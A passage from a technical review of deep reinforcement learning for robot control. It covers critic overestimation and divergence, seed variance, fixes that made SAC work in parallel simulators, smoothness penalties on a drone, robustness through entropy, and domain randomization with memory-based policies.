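The first gradient shows how to change the action to get a higher estimate, and the second converts this into a change of weights. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this update also produces overestimates under certain conditions. The update moves the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly, and some of those ratings are wrong. The critic's next target uses the policy's new action, so the error spreads to earlier states and the policy moves further in the wrong direction. Trying the overrated action can correct the critic, but only around the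 states and actions that the agent visits.

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" tested whether the critic overestimates returns in practice. It used DDPG, an off-policy algorithm older than SAC, on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the returns the policy actually earned over 1,000 episodes.

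Their remedy, which SAC also uses, is to train two critics and take the lower estimate:

y = r + γ · min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

where a′ is now the policy's own action. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the lower estimate is on average 0.56σ too low. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer this error to the opposite one. The policy avoids actions that look poor, so underestimates spread less than overestimates.

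"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" introduced TD3, an algorithm that limits overestimation by using the smaller of two value estimates. The paper also tested versions of TD3 with one component removed at a time, using ten runs per version. Without the smaller-estimate rule, the average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and by about 44% on both Hopper and Walker2d, but rose slightly on HalfCheetah. Overestimation was therefore a serious problem on three of the four simulated robots.

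Underestimation can also be harmful, because the algorithm may rate a good action too low to try it. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats underestimation as a separate problem.

### Estimates that grow without limit

A critic's estimates can also diverge, growing until they are useless. This can happen when training combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and *function approximation*, in which one set of shared weights produces the estimates for all states. Sutton and Barto call this combination the "deadly triad" in their textbook on reinforcement learning.

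An example with a single weight w shows how it works. Suppose the critic's estimate for the current policy's action is w in state 1 and 2w in state 2. State 1 leads to state 2, where the policy's action ends the episode. Every reward is 0, so the correct value of w is 0. After a step from state 1, the target is γ·2w, and the update is

w ← w + η(2γw − w) = w · [1 + η(2γ − 1)]

With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, each of these updates multiplies w by 1.098. Raising the estimate for state 1 raises the estimate for state 2 by twice as much, so the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. After 50 updates, an initial error of 1 grows to more than 100.

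A step from state 2 has a target of 0 and multiplies w by 0.6. If the agent follows its current policy, each step from state 1 leads to a step from state 2. Together they multiply w by 0.66, so the error shrinks toward zero. But if the replay pool comes from an older policy that usually took a different action in state 2, it contains many steps from state 1 and few steps from state 2 that use the current policy's action. With these numbers, w grows if the ratio is six to one or higher.

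Removing any one of the three ingredients fixes the problem in the example. If the critic stored a separate value for each state, raising one estimate would not change the other. If it trained on complete returns instead of its own estimates, every target would be 0.

Most off-policy algorithms keep all three and try to limit the damage. They compute targets with a *target network*, a copy of the critic that changes slowly. After each update, the copy's weights θ′ move a small share τ of the way towards the critic's weights θ:

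θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′

In the one-weight example, a slow copy only delays the growth, because it eventually catches up with the critic. Fujimoto and colleagues tested different values of τ on Hopper. With a fixed policy, the estimates settled at similar levels even when the copy followed the critic immediately (τ = 1). When the policy was also learning, and so adapting to the critic's errors, a fast copy made the estimates diverge. TD3 therefore updates the policy once for every two critic updates, to give the critic more time to reduce its errors.

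PPO is less exposed to this instability because it is on-policy.

### Implementation, settings and random seeds

*Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018), as cited by Irpan, found that different implementations of the same algorithm scored differently with identical settings. It also found that multiplying the reward by a constant could change performance significantly, although this doesn't change which policy is best. For example, in SAC with a fixed entropy weight α, multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the balance between reward and randomness as dividing α by ten, so the agent explores less.

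In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues traced most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, its predecessor, to details of the code, such as how it scaled rewards and initialised networks. Similarly, Fujimoto and colleagues changed DDPG's network, settings and exploration noise but not its update rules, and its best average return on HalfCheetah rose from 3,306 to 8,577, while its returns on Hopper and the four-legged robot fell slightly. A researcher who compared a new algorithm with the original DDPG on HalfCheetah could easily have credited the new algorithm with a gain that came from better settings.

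The random seed alone can also determine whether training succeeds. Irpan trained an agent to balance a simulated pendulum, one of the easiest tasks in the field, ten times with different random seeds. Three of the runs failed, a failure rate that he wrote "counts as working."

Eight years later, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) found the same failure rate on one task in a much larger study, *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks with 100 seeds per task, and 30% of the PPO runs failed on a task where the agent has to swing up a pendulum. The algorithm and task differ from Irpan's, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the problem remains.

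The usual practice of reporting a mean with an error band can hide these failures. If 70 of 100 runs score 800 and the other 30 score 0, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 370. A band of one standard deviation around the mean then extends from roughly 190 to 930, which excludes every failed run. The standard error is only about 37, because it measures uncertainty about the mean, not the spread of the runs.

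Tanaka and Mahmood instead report the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible score. They also ran two versions of TD-MPC, an algorithm that learns a model of how the world responds and plans with it. The table gives results from the last 100,000 training steps, in percent of the maximum score. The percentiles are averaged over 48 tasks, and the spread is averaged over the 21 tasks on which every algorithm's better runs scored reasonably well.

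| Algorithm | Training steps | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 21 | 30 | 39 | 33 |
| SAC | 1 million | 26 | 32 | 41 | 25 |
| TD-MPC | 0.5 million | 42 | 49 | 53 | 11 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.5 million | 39 | 50 | 54 | 17 |

In comparable tests of supervised learning, such as image classification, the spread was never above 5%.

The medians are good evidence that PPO and SAC failed to find better policies that were available. All four algorithms used the same simulated tasks, so simulator error can't explain why PPO and SAC typically scored 17 to 20 points lower. Part of the difference may come from the random exploration that PPO and SAC add during training, which lowers these scores. They also used the same default settings on every task, and tuning might have raised their scores.

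These failure rates may not apply to the usual way of training robots, because Tanaka and Mahmood deliberately avoided running many simulations in parallel, whereas Rudin and colleagues ran thousands. Tanaka and Mahmood also found that normalising the signals inside PPO's networks narrowed the spread, but the same change did little for SAC.

### Why SAC failed in a parallel simulator

By 2025, most researchers trained walking robots using PPO with thousands of simulated robots. In *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, Raffin (2025) asked why almost nobody used other algorithms. He works on training real robots directly, and PPO needs too much data for that. If SAC worked in this simulated setup, the same algorithm could train a policy in simulation and continue training it on the real robot.

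He started with an easy task, in which a simulated Unitree A1, a small quadruped, walks on flat ground at a commanded velocity. PPO reached an average return of about 30 within five minutes, and a return above 15 meant the task was almost solved. SAC with its default settings did not improve, however long it trained.

The simulated robots were making enormous random movements, so Raffin looked at the actions. The simulator computes the target angle of each joint as

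target angle = default angle + 0.25 × action

and it allowed actions from −100 to 100. An action of 100 asks the joint to turn 25 radians, or about 1,430°, from its default position.

These limits hardly affected PPO. It draws its first actions from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1, so nearly all of them lie between −3 and 3. Even after training, fewer than 0.1% of its actions were outside −5 to 5.

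SAC uses the limits to scale its actions. It draws a number x from a normal distribution, squashes it to between −1 and 1 with the function tanh, and stretches the result to fill the permitted range. Here that gives

action = 100 · tanh(x)

If x also has a standard deviation of 1, only 4% of SAC's first actions for a joint lie between −5 and 5. Half of them command the joint to turn more than 840° from its default position. The robot has twelve joints, so the chance that all of them get a sensible target at once is practically zero, and SAC almost never tried anything resembling a step despite exploring vigorously.

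Raffin reduced the range to 3% of its original size, and SAC began to learn a little. It solved the task after he also gave it a larger network, like PPO's, and a lower initial entropy weight. But training took 12 minutes, compared with 6 for PPO, the results were inconsistent, and the robot tended to hold one leg in the air.

In a second post, subtitled *Tuning for Speed*, Raffin set the limits for each joint from the actions of a trained PPO policy, leaving out the most extreme 5%. An automatic search then tried 100 combinations of settings and scored each after five minutes of training. SAC's defaults use about one network update per step, which suits a single real robot, where data is scarce. The best settings from the search used about three updates per hundred simulated steps. Raffin retrained the top candidates to rule out results that depended on a lucky random seed. SAC now learned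 faster and produced a proper walk, and the same settings worked for several other robots on flat ground.

SAC also explored poorly on rough terrain. It could not learn to handle an inverted pyramid of steps, because its random movements never produced a successful step. It added independent noise to each action, and this noise largely cancels out over many actions. With a standard deviation of 1, independent noise adds up to a typical total of only 3.2 over ten actions, while noise held constant adds up to 10. When Raffin held the noise constant for ten actions at a time, the robot partly solved the task.

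He then changed the critic's target to include three real rewards before the first estimate:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃)

Each update now passes information about a fall or a successful step back three time steps instead of one. With this change, SAC solved the hardest terrain. It still scored slightly below PPO, and Raffin attributed the gap to rewards that other researchers had tuned for PPO. He plotted only three runs per version, though he says results varied little across the many others he ran.

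Raffin didn't change the simulator's physics, so SAC's initial failure came entirely from the training. But his fix depended on PPO having already solved the task, because he took the action limits from PPO's policy.

Sabatini, Li and Hutter (*Bridging the Gap*, 2026) remove this dependence by calculating the limits from how far each joint can safely turn. They also start SAC with a much smaller standard deviation, such as 0.15, so that the robot's first movements stay close to the default pose.

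Sabatini and colleagues also corrected the critic's targets for episodes that end because time has run out, as Rudin and colleagues had done for PPO. Suppose a robot would earn 1 point per step forever, with γ = 0.99. If the program treats a time-out like a fall, the target for the last step is 1 instead of 100. In PPO, adding the critic's current estimate of future reward to the last step works well enough, because the algorithm soon discards the data. SAC may reuse that step long after the critic and the policy have changed, so a stored estimate would go out of date. Sabatini and colleagues instead store the last observation before the reset and recompute the estimate each time the step is reused.

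*Bridging the Gap* reports that, with these changes and multi-step targets, SAC matched PPO on rough terrain in simulation for seven legged robots. The experiments used a single set of settings and the rewards designed for PPO, which makes Raffin's explanation for the remaining difference less likely. The paper's project page attributes SAC's poor record to "a handful of fixable bugs".

However, tight limits may make it harder for a robot to recover from a strong shove. Raffin relays a colleague's observation that policies sometimes command angles a joint can't reach, because a distant target makes the joint's controller push harder. Limits based on the joint's range could rule out these commands and the extra force they produce.

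### Detecting a shortfall

Nobody knows the highest score available in a simulator, so a team can't measure exactly how far its policy falls short of it. But if another policy scores higher in the same simulator, the shortfall is at least the difference between the two policies' scores.

The simplest test is to train with several random seeds. If 30% of runs fail, there is a 34% chance that three runs will all succeed and the team will miss the problem. With nine runs, that chance falls to 4%. A team that needs only one working policy has a 97% chance of getting at least one from three runs. It then has to choose between them, and picking the one with the highest simulated score favours policies that exploit the simulator.

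Similar scores across several runs don't rule out a shortfall, because all the runs may have stopped at the same local optimum. Trying a second algorithm is a stronger check. Raffin concluded from PPO's success on the A1 task that the task was solvable and that the fault lay in SAC or its settings. The comparison also depends on the training budget. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAC generally needed fewer simulated steps than PPO, but that PPO with parallel simulation often reached a competitive score in less time. PPO can therefore look poor when the training limit is set in steps, as can SAC when it is set in hours.

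If every algorithm fails, the team should check the task itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Experiments and Benchmark for Solving Robotic Reaching Tasks*, Aumjaud, McAuliffe and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to bring its tip to a target. All seven algorithms learned to reach a fixed target. When the target moved to a random position in each episode, the algorithms came within 5 cm of it in 2% to 5% of episodes, no better than random movement. Adding Hindsight Experience Replay, which relabels failed attempts as if the position reached had been the goal, raised success to 67% for SAC and 64% for TD3. On the real arm, only the policies trained with this method succeeded with random targets.

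Aumjaud and colleagues credit Hindsight Experience Replay's exploration and suspect that poor settings held the other seven algorithms back. Their description of the task suggests a simpler explanation. All the algorithms received the arm's joint angles and the position of its tip, but only Hindsight Experience Replay also received the position of the target. If the description is accurate, the other seven had no information about where to reach, and tuning would not have helped.

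A hand-built controller, like the one for ANYmal, provides a baseline that doesn't depend on learning. A planner can serve the same purpose even if it can't run on the robot. Irpan cites work from 2012 in which a planner with direct access to the simulator found good movements for similar simulated robots in nearly real time, without any training. A learned policy that beats the baseline may still be far from the best available, especially if the baseline is weak.

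Some checks take only minutes. Watching the simulated robots and plotting their actions was enough to reveal SAC's problem. Comparing the critic's estimates with actual returns, as Fujimoto and colleagues did, shows whether the critic overestimates them. Raffin found the exploration failure on the pyramid by training on that terrain alone and then lowering the steps until the robot could learn something.

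### Passing in simulation with no margin

A policy can score well in simulation even when training fell short. Many tests record only whether the robot finished the task, and a mediocre policy can finish nearly every time if the simulated conditions are mild.

Suppose a robot receives one random push per second for 20 seconds. The pushes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in simulation and 1.5 in reality. The robot falls if a push in either direction exceeds 3 under a weak policy or 5 under a strong one.

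| Policy | Stays up for 20 seconds in simulation | Stays up for 20 seconds on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (withstands pushes up to 3) | 95% | 39% |
| Strong (withstands pushes up to 5) | over 99.9% | 98% |

The two policies differ by about 5 points in simulation but by 59 points on the robot. A team looking only at the simulation results could easily dismiss the difference as noise or decide it was not worth another week of training.

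A team that trained only the weak policy would see its success rate fall from 95% in simulation to 39% on the robot, and would probably blame the simulator. The simulator does underestimate the pushes, but the same error lowers the strong policy's success rate by only about 2 points. The team could fix the failure by either making the simulator more accurate or training a better policy. It could also have found the weakness before using the robot by raising the simulated pushes to a standard deviation of 2. At that level, the weak policy would have stayed up only 6% of the time and the strong one 78%.

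## How the algorithm shapes a policy's robustness

Two policies can earn the same return in simulation and behave very differently on a robot. In reaching experiments by Aumjaud and colleagues, TD3 and TRPO both learned to bring a simulated arm's tip within 5 cm of a fixed target every time, with the same average return of −0.12. On the real arm, the TD3 policy succeeded in every episode and the TRPO policy in none. SAC had also succeeded every time in simulation, but it succeeded in only 35% of episodes on the real arm, while PPO succeeded in all of them.

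This result isn't enough to rank the algorithms, because only the best of ten runs of each was tested on the arm, and another TRPO run might have worked. The arm also started in the same posture with the same target each time, so the 100 test episodes nearly repeated one movement. Still, the simulated scores did not predict the difference. When many policies score about equally well, the algorithm's objective, its exploration noise and chance determine which one training produces.

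### Why policies jerk the motors

In a typical tracking task, the reward depends on how close the robot is to its target, not on how hard the motors work. Suppose a policy alternates between full forward and full reverse commands to a joint every 10 ms, and each command accelerates the joint at 100 radians/s². The joint then swings back and forth by aΔt²/4, where a is the acceleration and Δt is the time between switches. This swing is only 0.0025 radians, or about 0.14°, so a reward based on the joint's angle barely changes.

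This switching does no harm in a simulator with idealised motors. In a real motor, heat is proportional to the square of the current, so a current that alternates between its two extremes produces as much heat as a constant maximum current while doing almost no useful work. The switching also wears out the gears. Because a real motor responds late and unevenly, the forward and reverse pushes may no longer cancel.

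Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents learn this behaviour even without complicated physics. In their simplest task, the agent observed the distance to a goal and chose how far to move, so the perfect action was to move by exactly that distance. Instead, agents learned something close to an on/off switch and oscillated around the goal. Mysore and colleagues suspect that agents learn the oscillation early in training and then get stuck in it, which would make it a local optimum like HalfCheetah's travel on its back.

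They also noticed that policies become jerkier when they act much faster than the machine can respond, which the arithmetic above may explain. The swing shrinks with the square of the time between commands, so a policy that acts twice as often can switch between extremes with a quarter of the effect on its reward.

The choice of algorithm also affects how smooth a policy's commands are. On a simulated pendulum, SAC and TD3 earned similar average returns of −140 and −153, but TD3's commands were nearly five times as rough by the measure that Mysore and colleagues devised. They suspect that SAC's random actions help it explore and so find smoother policies.

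### Smoothness losses on a drone

Mysore and colleagues' remedy, called CAPS, adds two penalties to whatever objective J the algorithm already maximises:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T · ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S · ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖

The first penalty is temporal and grows when the policy's action changes a lot from one step to the next. The second is spatial and grows when the action in state s_t differs from the action in s̄, a copy of s_t with a little random noise added. This discourages the policy from reacting strongly to small differences in state. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of the temporal and spatial penalties. Both penalties reduce L_π, the sensitivity of the policy's actions to its inputs, which appeared in the first section's bound on the performance gap.

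They tested this on a real quadcopter that had to rotate at the speeds a pilot commanded. They compared it with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose designers had tried to make control smooth by heavily engineering the rewards, and with a PID controller, a standard method that calculates commands from the current error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. Roughness is the average frequency in the motor commands, weighted by amplitude, so rapid large swings raise it most.

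| Controller | Error in simulation (°/s) | Error in flight (°/s) | Current in flight (A) | Roughness in simulation | Roughness in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.30 |
| PPO, temporal penalty only | 11.36 | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| PPO, spatial penalty only | 16.66 | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| PPO, both penalties | 9.26 | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

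With both penalties, the drone drew 79% less current than with Neuroflight, and its commands were 96% smoother. However, its tracking error was 79% higher. Mysore and colleagues consider an error below 10° per second acceptable for flight, but that might be too high for racing. In the air, the PID controller tracked better than any of the learned controllers, although in simulation it had looked clearly worse than Neuroflight.

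With the temporal penalty alone, the policy's commands were very smooth in simulation but about twenty times rougher in flight. The policy had learned to act smoothly along simulated sequences of states, and a real drone's readings jump in ways those sequences didn't include. Adding the spatial penalty made the policy much less sensitive to such jumps.

The Neuroflight figures come from the best policy its designers had, while the PPO figures are averages over ten training runs. All ten policies trained with both penalties were fit to fly, compared with only a handful of Neuroflight's. The comparison doesn't show that the penalties caused the whole improvement, because Mysore and colleagues also replaced Neuroflight's complicated reward with a simple one.

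### Penalties in the reward, and filters

Most roboticists put the smoothness penalty in the reward instead, subtracting something like w·‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² at each step. This often works, as it did when Rudin and colleagues penalised abrupt changes in joint targets while training an ANYmal robot to walk. But the agent learns about such a penalty only indirectly, through returns and the critic's estimates of them, while CAPS directly calculates how to change the network's weights to make its output smoother.

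A reward penalty also discourages exploration. If the algorithm adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each action, the noise alone makes the average squared change between consecutive actions 2σ² per joint, even when the policy's intended action stays the same. A large penalty at the start of training therefore favours an agent that stops exploring. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) start with small penalties and increase them as the simulated robot learns to stay up for longer, which they say makes exploration considerably simpler.

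Too strong a smoothness penalty makes a policy sluggish, wherever the penalty is applied, and a robot catching its balance needs to be able to move its leg abruptly. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested agents on simulated tasks that required precise patterns of action. CAPS produced the least fluctuation but scored −18.6 and −20.7 on two tests, compared with −14.3 and −14.2 for a method designed to suppress zigzagging actions while allowing steady change.

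Smoothing a trained policy's commands with a filter can make control worse, because the filter delays the commands and the policy has learned to expect an immediate response. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a trained network in their one-number task, some caused mild overshoot and oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control. Training with the filter in place worked on simple tasks if the agent also received a history of past states, but it did not work on the drone.

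### A policy that is sure of the wrong world

A smooth policy can still rest on wrong assumptions about its environment, and ordinary training doesn't prepare it for that. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem with a guessing game in which the agent must name the piece of clothing in a picture. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again with the same picture.

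An agent that labels pictures can learn the right answer for every training picture, so the best policy in training is to give that answer immediately. A standard algorithm learned this policy. When the policy was wrong about a new picture, it repeated the same wrong answer at every step, because a policy without memory chooses its action from the current observation alone, and the observation hadn't changed.

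Suppose that, given the agent's evidence, a new picture has a 0.7 probability of being a shirt, 0.2 of being a coat and 0.1 of being a dress, and that an episode ends after 20 guesses.

| Strategy | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Repeat the likeliest answer | 6.0 |
| Guess at random, in proportion to the square root of each probability | 1.6 |
| Try the answers in order of probability, dropping each one that fails | 0.4 |

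The random strategy is the best one possible without memory. Because of the square root, it tries unlikely answers at rates above their probabilities; otherwise, they could take very long to find. In training, where the agent knows every answer, all three strategies earn the same return, so maximizing return does not favor the better ones.

A robot can get stuck in the same way. If it pulls on a drawer and the drawer sticks, its observation stays the same, so a deterministic, memoryless policy will pull with the same force again. If every simulated drawer opened at the first pull, the agent had no need to learn another method.

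Ghosh and colleagues describe the situation as a partially observed problem that they call an *epistemic POMDP*. Let D be everything the agent could learn from its training worlds, and P(M|D) the probability, given that evidence, that the true world is M. Each test episode then amounts to drawing a world M from this distribution without telling the agent which one it is. The policy to look for is the one that maximises

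E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M|D)

The best policy under uncertainty can differ from the one that maximises the return in the training worlds, and it can consist of actions that are second-best in every possible world. In another of their examples, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. Training favours the map because the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly. If it then misreads one new map in ten, it would have done better to look through the windows, even though in each individual zoo a robot that could read the map would do better to use it.

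To find an approximate solution, Ghosh and colleagues train four policies, each on a different random selection of the training worlds, and penalise them for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of them favours. On four video games with 200 training levels each, it scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. When PPO trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, its score on new levels fell as training continued, until it was below that of the untrained, random policy.

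However, this evidence comes from games, and the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. The theory likewise assumes that the agent's prior beliefs about possible worlds are accurate. For a real robot, the range of possibilities must therefore include the errors the simulator actually makes. The same assumption limited the stopping test of Muratore and colleagues.

### What rewarding randomness protects against

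SAC's entropy bonus, weighted by α, can also protect a policy against changes in the world. Suppose a robot can push a block to its goal by three routes, with returns of 10, 9.5 and 9. For a single choice like this, the objective makes the probability of each route proportional to exp(return/α). Suppose an obstacle then blocks the best route, reducing its return to 0.

| Training objective | Average return, all routes open | Average return, best route blocked |
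|---|---|---|
| Return only | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Return plus entropy, α = 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Return plus entropy, α = 1 | 9.7 | 4.6 |

The policy with α = 1 gives up 3% of its return and still reaches the goal about half the time when the best route is closed. The policy with α = 0.1 takes the best route over 99% of the time and has almost no protection if that route is closed.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turned this intuition into a guarantee. They imagine an adversary who can change the world, within limits, to hurt the policy. When the adversary changes the reward, the worst reward function it can choose is r − log π(a|s), with α = 1. The average of this reward is the policy's return plus entropy. The new reward is lowest, relative to the original, for the actions the policy takes most often, so a policy that spreads its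 actions loses less. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) had already connected entropy with changes in the reward.

Changes to the physics are more relevant to robots. Let p be the training dynamics, p̃ the changed dynamics, T the number of steps in an episode and J_ME the expected return plus entropy. Eysenbach and Levine prove that

min J_ME(π; p̃, r) ≥ T · exp( J_ME(π; p, r̄) )

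r̄ = (1/T) · log r + H(s′ | s, a)

where the minimum is over the worlds the adversary may choose, and H(s′ | s, a) measures how random the next state is. So if the policy does well on r̄ in the training world, it can't do very badly on r in any of the changed worlds.

The adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many, as long as the total change is at most ε. A change adds a lot to the total if it makes an outcome that was likely in training very unlikely. For agents that choose from a finite list of actions, the total change that the policy can withstand is at least T times its average entropy, so a more random policy is protected against larger changes.

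The proof holds only under demanding conditions. The reward has to be positive, and the agent has to train on r̄, a pessimistic version of it, because the proof doesn't guarantee robustness for the same reward the agent trains on. If the randomness of the physics varies from state to state, computing r̄ requires a good model of that randomness. The physics also has to be random, but many robot simulators compute one exact next state. A solid new obstacle makes some outcomes impossible, so, strictly speaking, it exceeds any budget for changes to the physics.

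Eysenbach and Levine's simulated experiments suggest that the benefit also holds in cases the proof doesn't cover. They trained SAC and TD3 to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the most harmful way to shift the hole. Both algorithms succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. Only SAC still did so at 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither could cope with larger shifts. SAC's policy also often pushed a puck around an obstacle that was absent in training, while TD3's policy nearly always hit the obstacle. In another test, they moved the puck during the episode, and only the policy trained with the largest α handled big displacements.

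Relying on a large α is difficult in practice. Seo and colleagues start α at 0.001 when training humanoids with SAC, because a large starting value sometimes made training unstable by causing the robots to explore too wildly. Many engineers also turn off the policy's randomness after training and run its average action on the robot. This makes movement steadier, but the guarantee applies only to the random policy.

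Ghosh and colleagues prove that entropy bonuses can fail badly when the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. A fixed bonus doesn't adjust to how uncertain the agent should be, so it can add too much randomness in a familiar maze, where one wrong turn may be a serious mistake, and too little in an unfamiliar one, where the agent would eventually get out by wandering. This result is compatible with Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee, which covers only changes within the budget.

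### Does the choice of algorithm change transfer?

If entropy helps, SAC might transfer better than PPO. But roboticists have mostly used PPO for transfer, so perhaps the alternatives perform badly when the physics varies. Hamed and colleagues tested both possibilities in simulation and also evaluated the planning algorithm TD-MPC2.

The algorithms trained policies on 18 simulated control tasks, with and without randomized physics, and the policies were then tested in two sets of 15 altered worlds. In the first set, masses and motor strengths were within 15% of their normal values. In the second, they were 15% to 30% above or below normal. Friction, damping and the lengths of the robot's parts also varied.

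No algorithm consistently performed best in either set, and the best one depended on the task. PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 could all benefit from randomized training, although broader randomization didn't always help. Hamed and colleagues found no evidence that SAC or TD-MPC2 is less suited to randomized training than PPO.

PPO's advantage in wall-clock time, mentioned in the previous section, reflects how people usually run these algorithms. PPO collected experience from 2,048 simulated worlds in parallel, while the other two algorithms used one each. For the transfer tests, Hamed and colleagues picked the best of six training runs for each algorithm, which favours algorithms whose results vary a lot. PPO's results varied most in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, so a typical PPO run may well transfer worse than the one tested.

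The altered worlds also used the same equations as the training world. None of them had an unmodeled delay or a different motor curve, the errors that made Minitaur fail. Similar results with heavier masses are therefore weak evidence about which algorithm would do better on a real robot with 20 ms of delay.

Seo and colleagues found that SAC and TD3 learned much faster than PPO in wall-clock time when they also had thousands of parallel simulations. They used FastSAC and FastTD3, versions of the two algorithms adapted to parallel simulation, to train two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. Training took 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, with rough ground, delayed actions, random pushes, and varied masses and friction. Their speed advantage over PPO was especially clear when the pushes came every one to three seconds, a condition in which PPO struggled.

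The main reason is that off-policy algorithms reuse their data, which saves more time when the simulation is slow, as it is on rough ground. Seo and colleagues also had to change the algorithms. For example, they average the two critics' estimates instead of taking the lower one. Taking the lower estimate had helped TD3 a lot in the experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues, but it made results worse in Seo and colleagues' set-up, which also normalises the signals inside the networks.

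The reward also complicates such comparisons. *FastTD3* (2025) reports that PPO and FastTD3 learned notably different gaits from the same reward function, and suggests that different algorithms may need different rewards. If engineers have spent years adjusting a reward until PPO's gait works on hardware, another algorithm may learn behaviour that the reward allows but PPO never produced. Its policy could then transfer worse even if it maximises return equally well. Seo and colleagues use fewer than ten reward terms, whereas earlier humanoid projects often used more than twenty, and keep the terms nearly the same for all three algorithms.

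Seo and colleagues also ran their policies on the physical robots. One G1 danced for more than two minutes, and others lifted a box and withstood pushes. They present these as demonstrations, with no success rates and no comparison to a PPO policy on the same hardware. The demonstrations are good evidence that policies trained off-policy can transfer to a full-sized task, but the measured advantage over PPO is in training speed.

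## Training across many simulated worlds, and where it falls short

Domain randomization is now a standard remedy for simulator error, and Rudin, Antonova, Seo and their colleagues all used it on the robots described earlier. Engineers train the policy in thousands of inaccurate simulated worlds rather than relying on making one accurate. They hope that a policy that works in all of them will also work in the real world.

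### One policy for many worlds

The method adds little to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. List the simulator's uncertain parameters, such as masses, friction and delays, and choose a range for each. Together, the ranges define a distribution ρ over simulated worlds.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a world μ from ρ and keep it fixed until the episode ends.
3. Run the current policy in that world without giving it the values in μ.
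4. Update the policy to raise its average return across the worlds drawn.

The goal is therefore to maximise

J_DR(π) = E[ J_μ(π) ], with μ drawn from ρ

where J_μ(π) is the policy's expected return in world μ.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used this method to train a seven-joint robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, many of them over wide ranges. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from 0.25 to 4 times normal, and joint damping ranged from 0.2 to 20 times normal. They drew these factors on a logarithmic scale, so a part was as likely to be lighter than normal as heavier. A uniform draw between 0.25 and 4 would have made it heavier than normal 80% of the time.

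Some quantities also changed within an episode. The simulator added new random noise to the sensor readings at every step. It also lengthened the normal 40 ms between actions by a random amount that averaged 1 to 8 ms, depending on the world.

The team made little effort to calibrate the simulator. When they sent the same commands to the real and simulated arms, the joints moved quite differently.

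### Why memory helps

A policy with memory can work out which world it is in from how the robot has responded so far, but without memory it has to choose actions that are tolerable in every world.

Suppose a robot must move a joint to a target, and each command moves the joint by m times the commanded amount. The motor strength m is 0.5 in some simulated worlds and 1.5 in others. If a policy without memory always commands k times the error it observes, each step multiplies the error by 1 − mk. With k = 1, the error halves at every step in both kinds of world, although the stronger motor overshoots each time. Any other k reduces the error more slowly in one of them. A policy with memory can calculate m from its first command and the resulting movement, then remove the remaining error with its second command.

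A wider range makes the compromise much worse. If m can be anywhere from 0.25 to 4, the share with the best worst-case result is k = 0.47, and even then the error may shrink by only 12% per step. Raising k above 0.5 would make the strongest motors overshoot further each time. The policy with memory still needs only two steps if its sensors are exact.

Peng and colleagues tested this on the arm. Their policy with memory used an LSTM, a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. In simulation, they tested every policy in randomized worlds.

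| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, given the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Succeeding in 8 of 12 trials with randomization, against none of 10 without it, is strong evidence that randomization helps. The evidence that memory helps is weaker, because even if the LSTM made no difference, chance would produce a lead as large as 25 of 28 against 8 of 12 about one time in ten.

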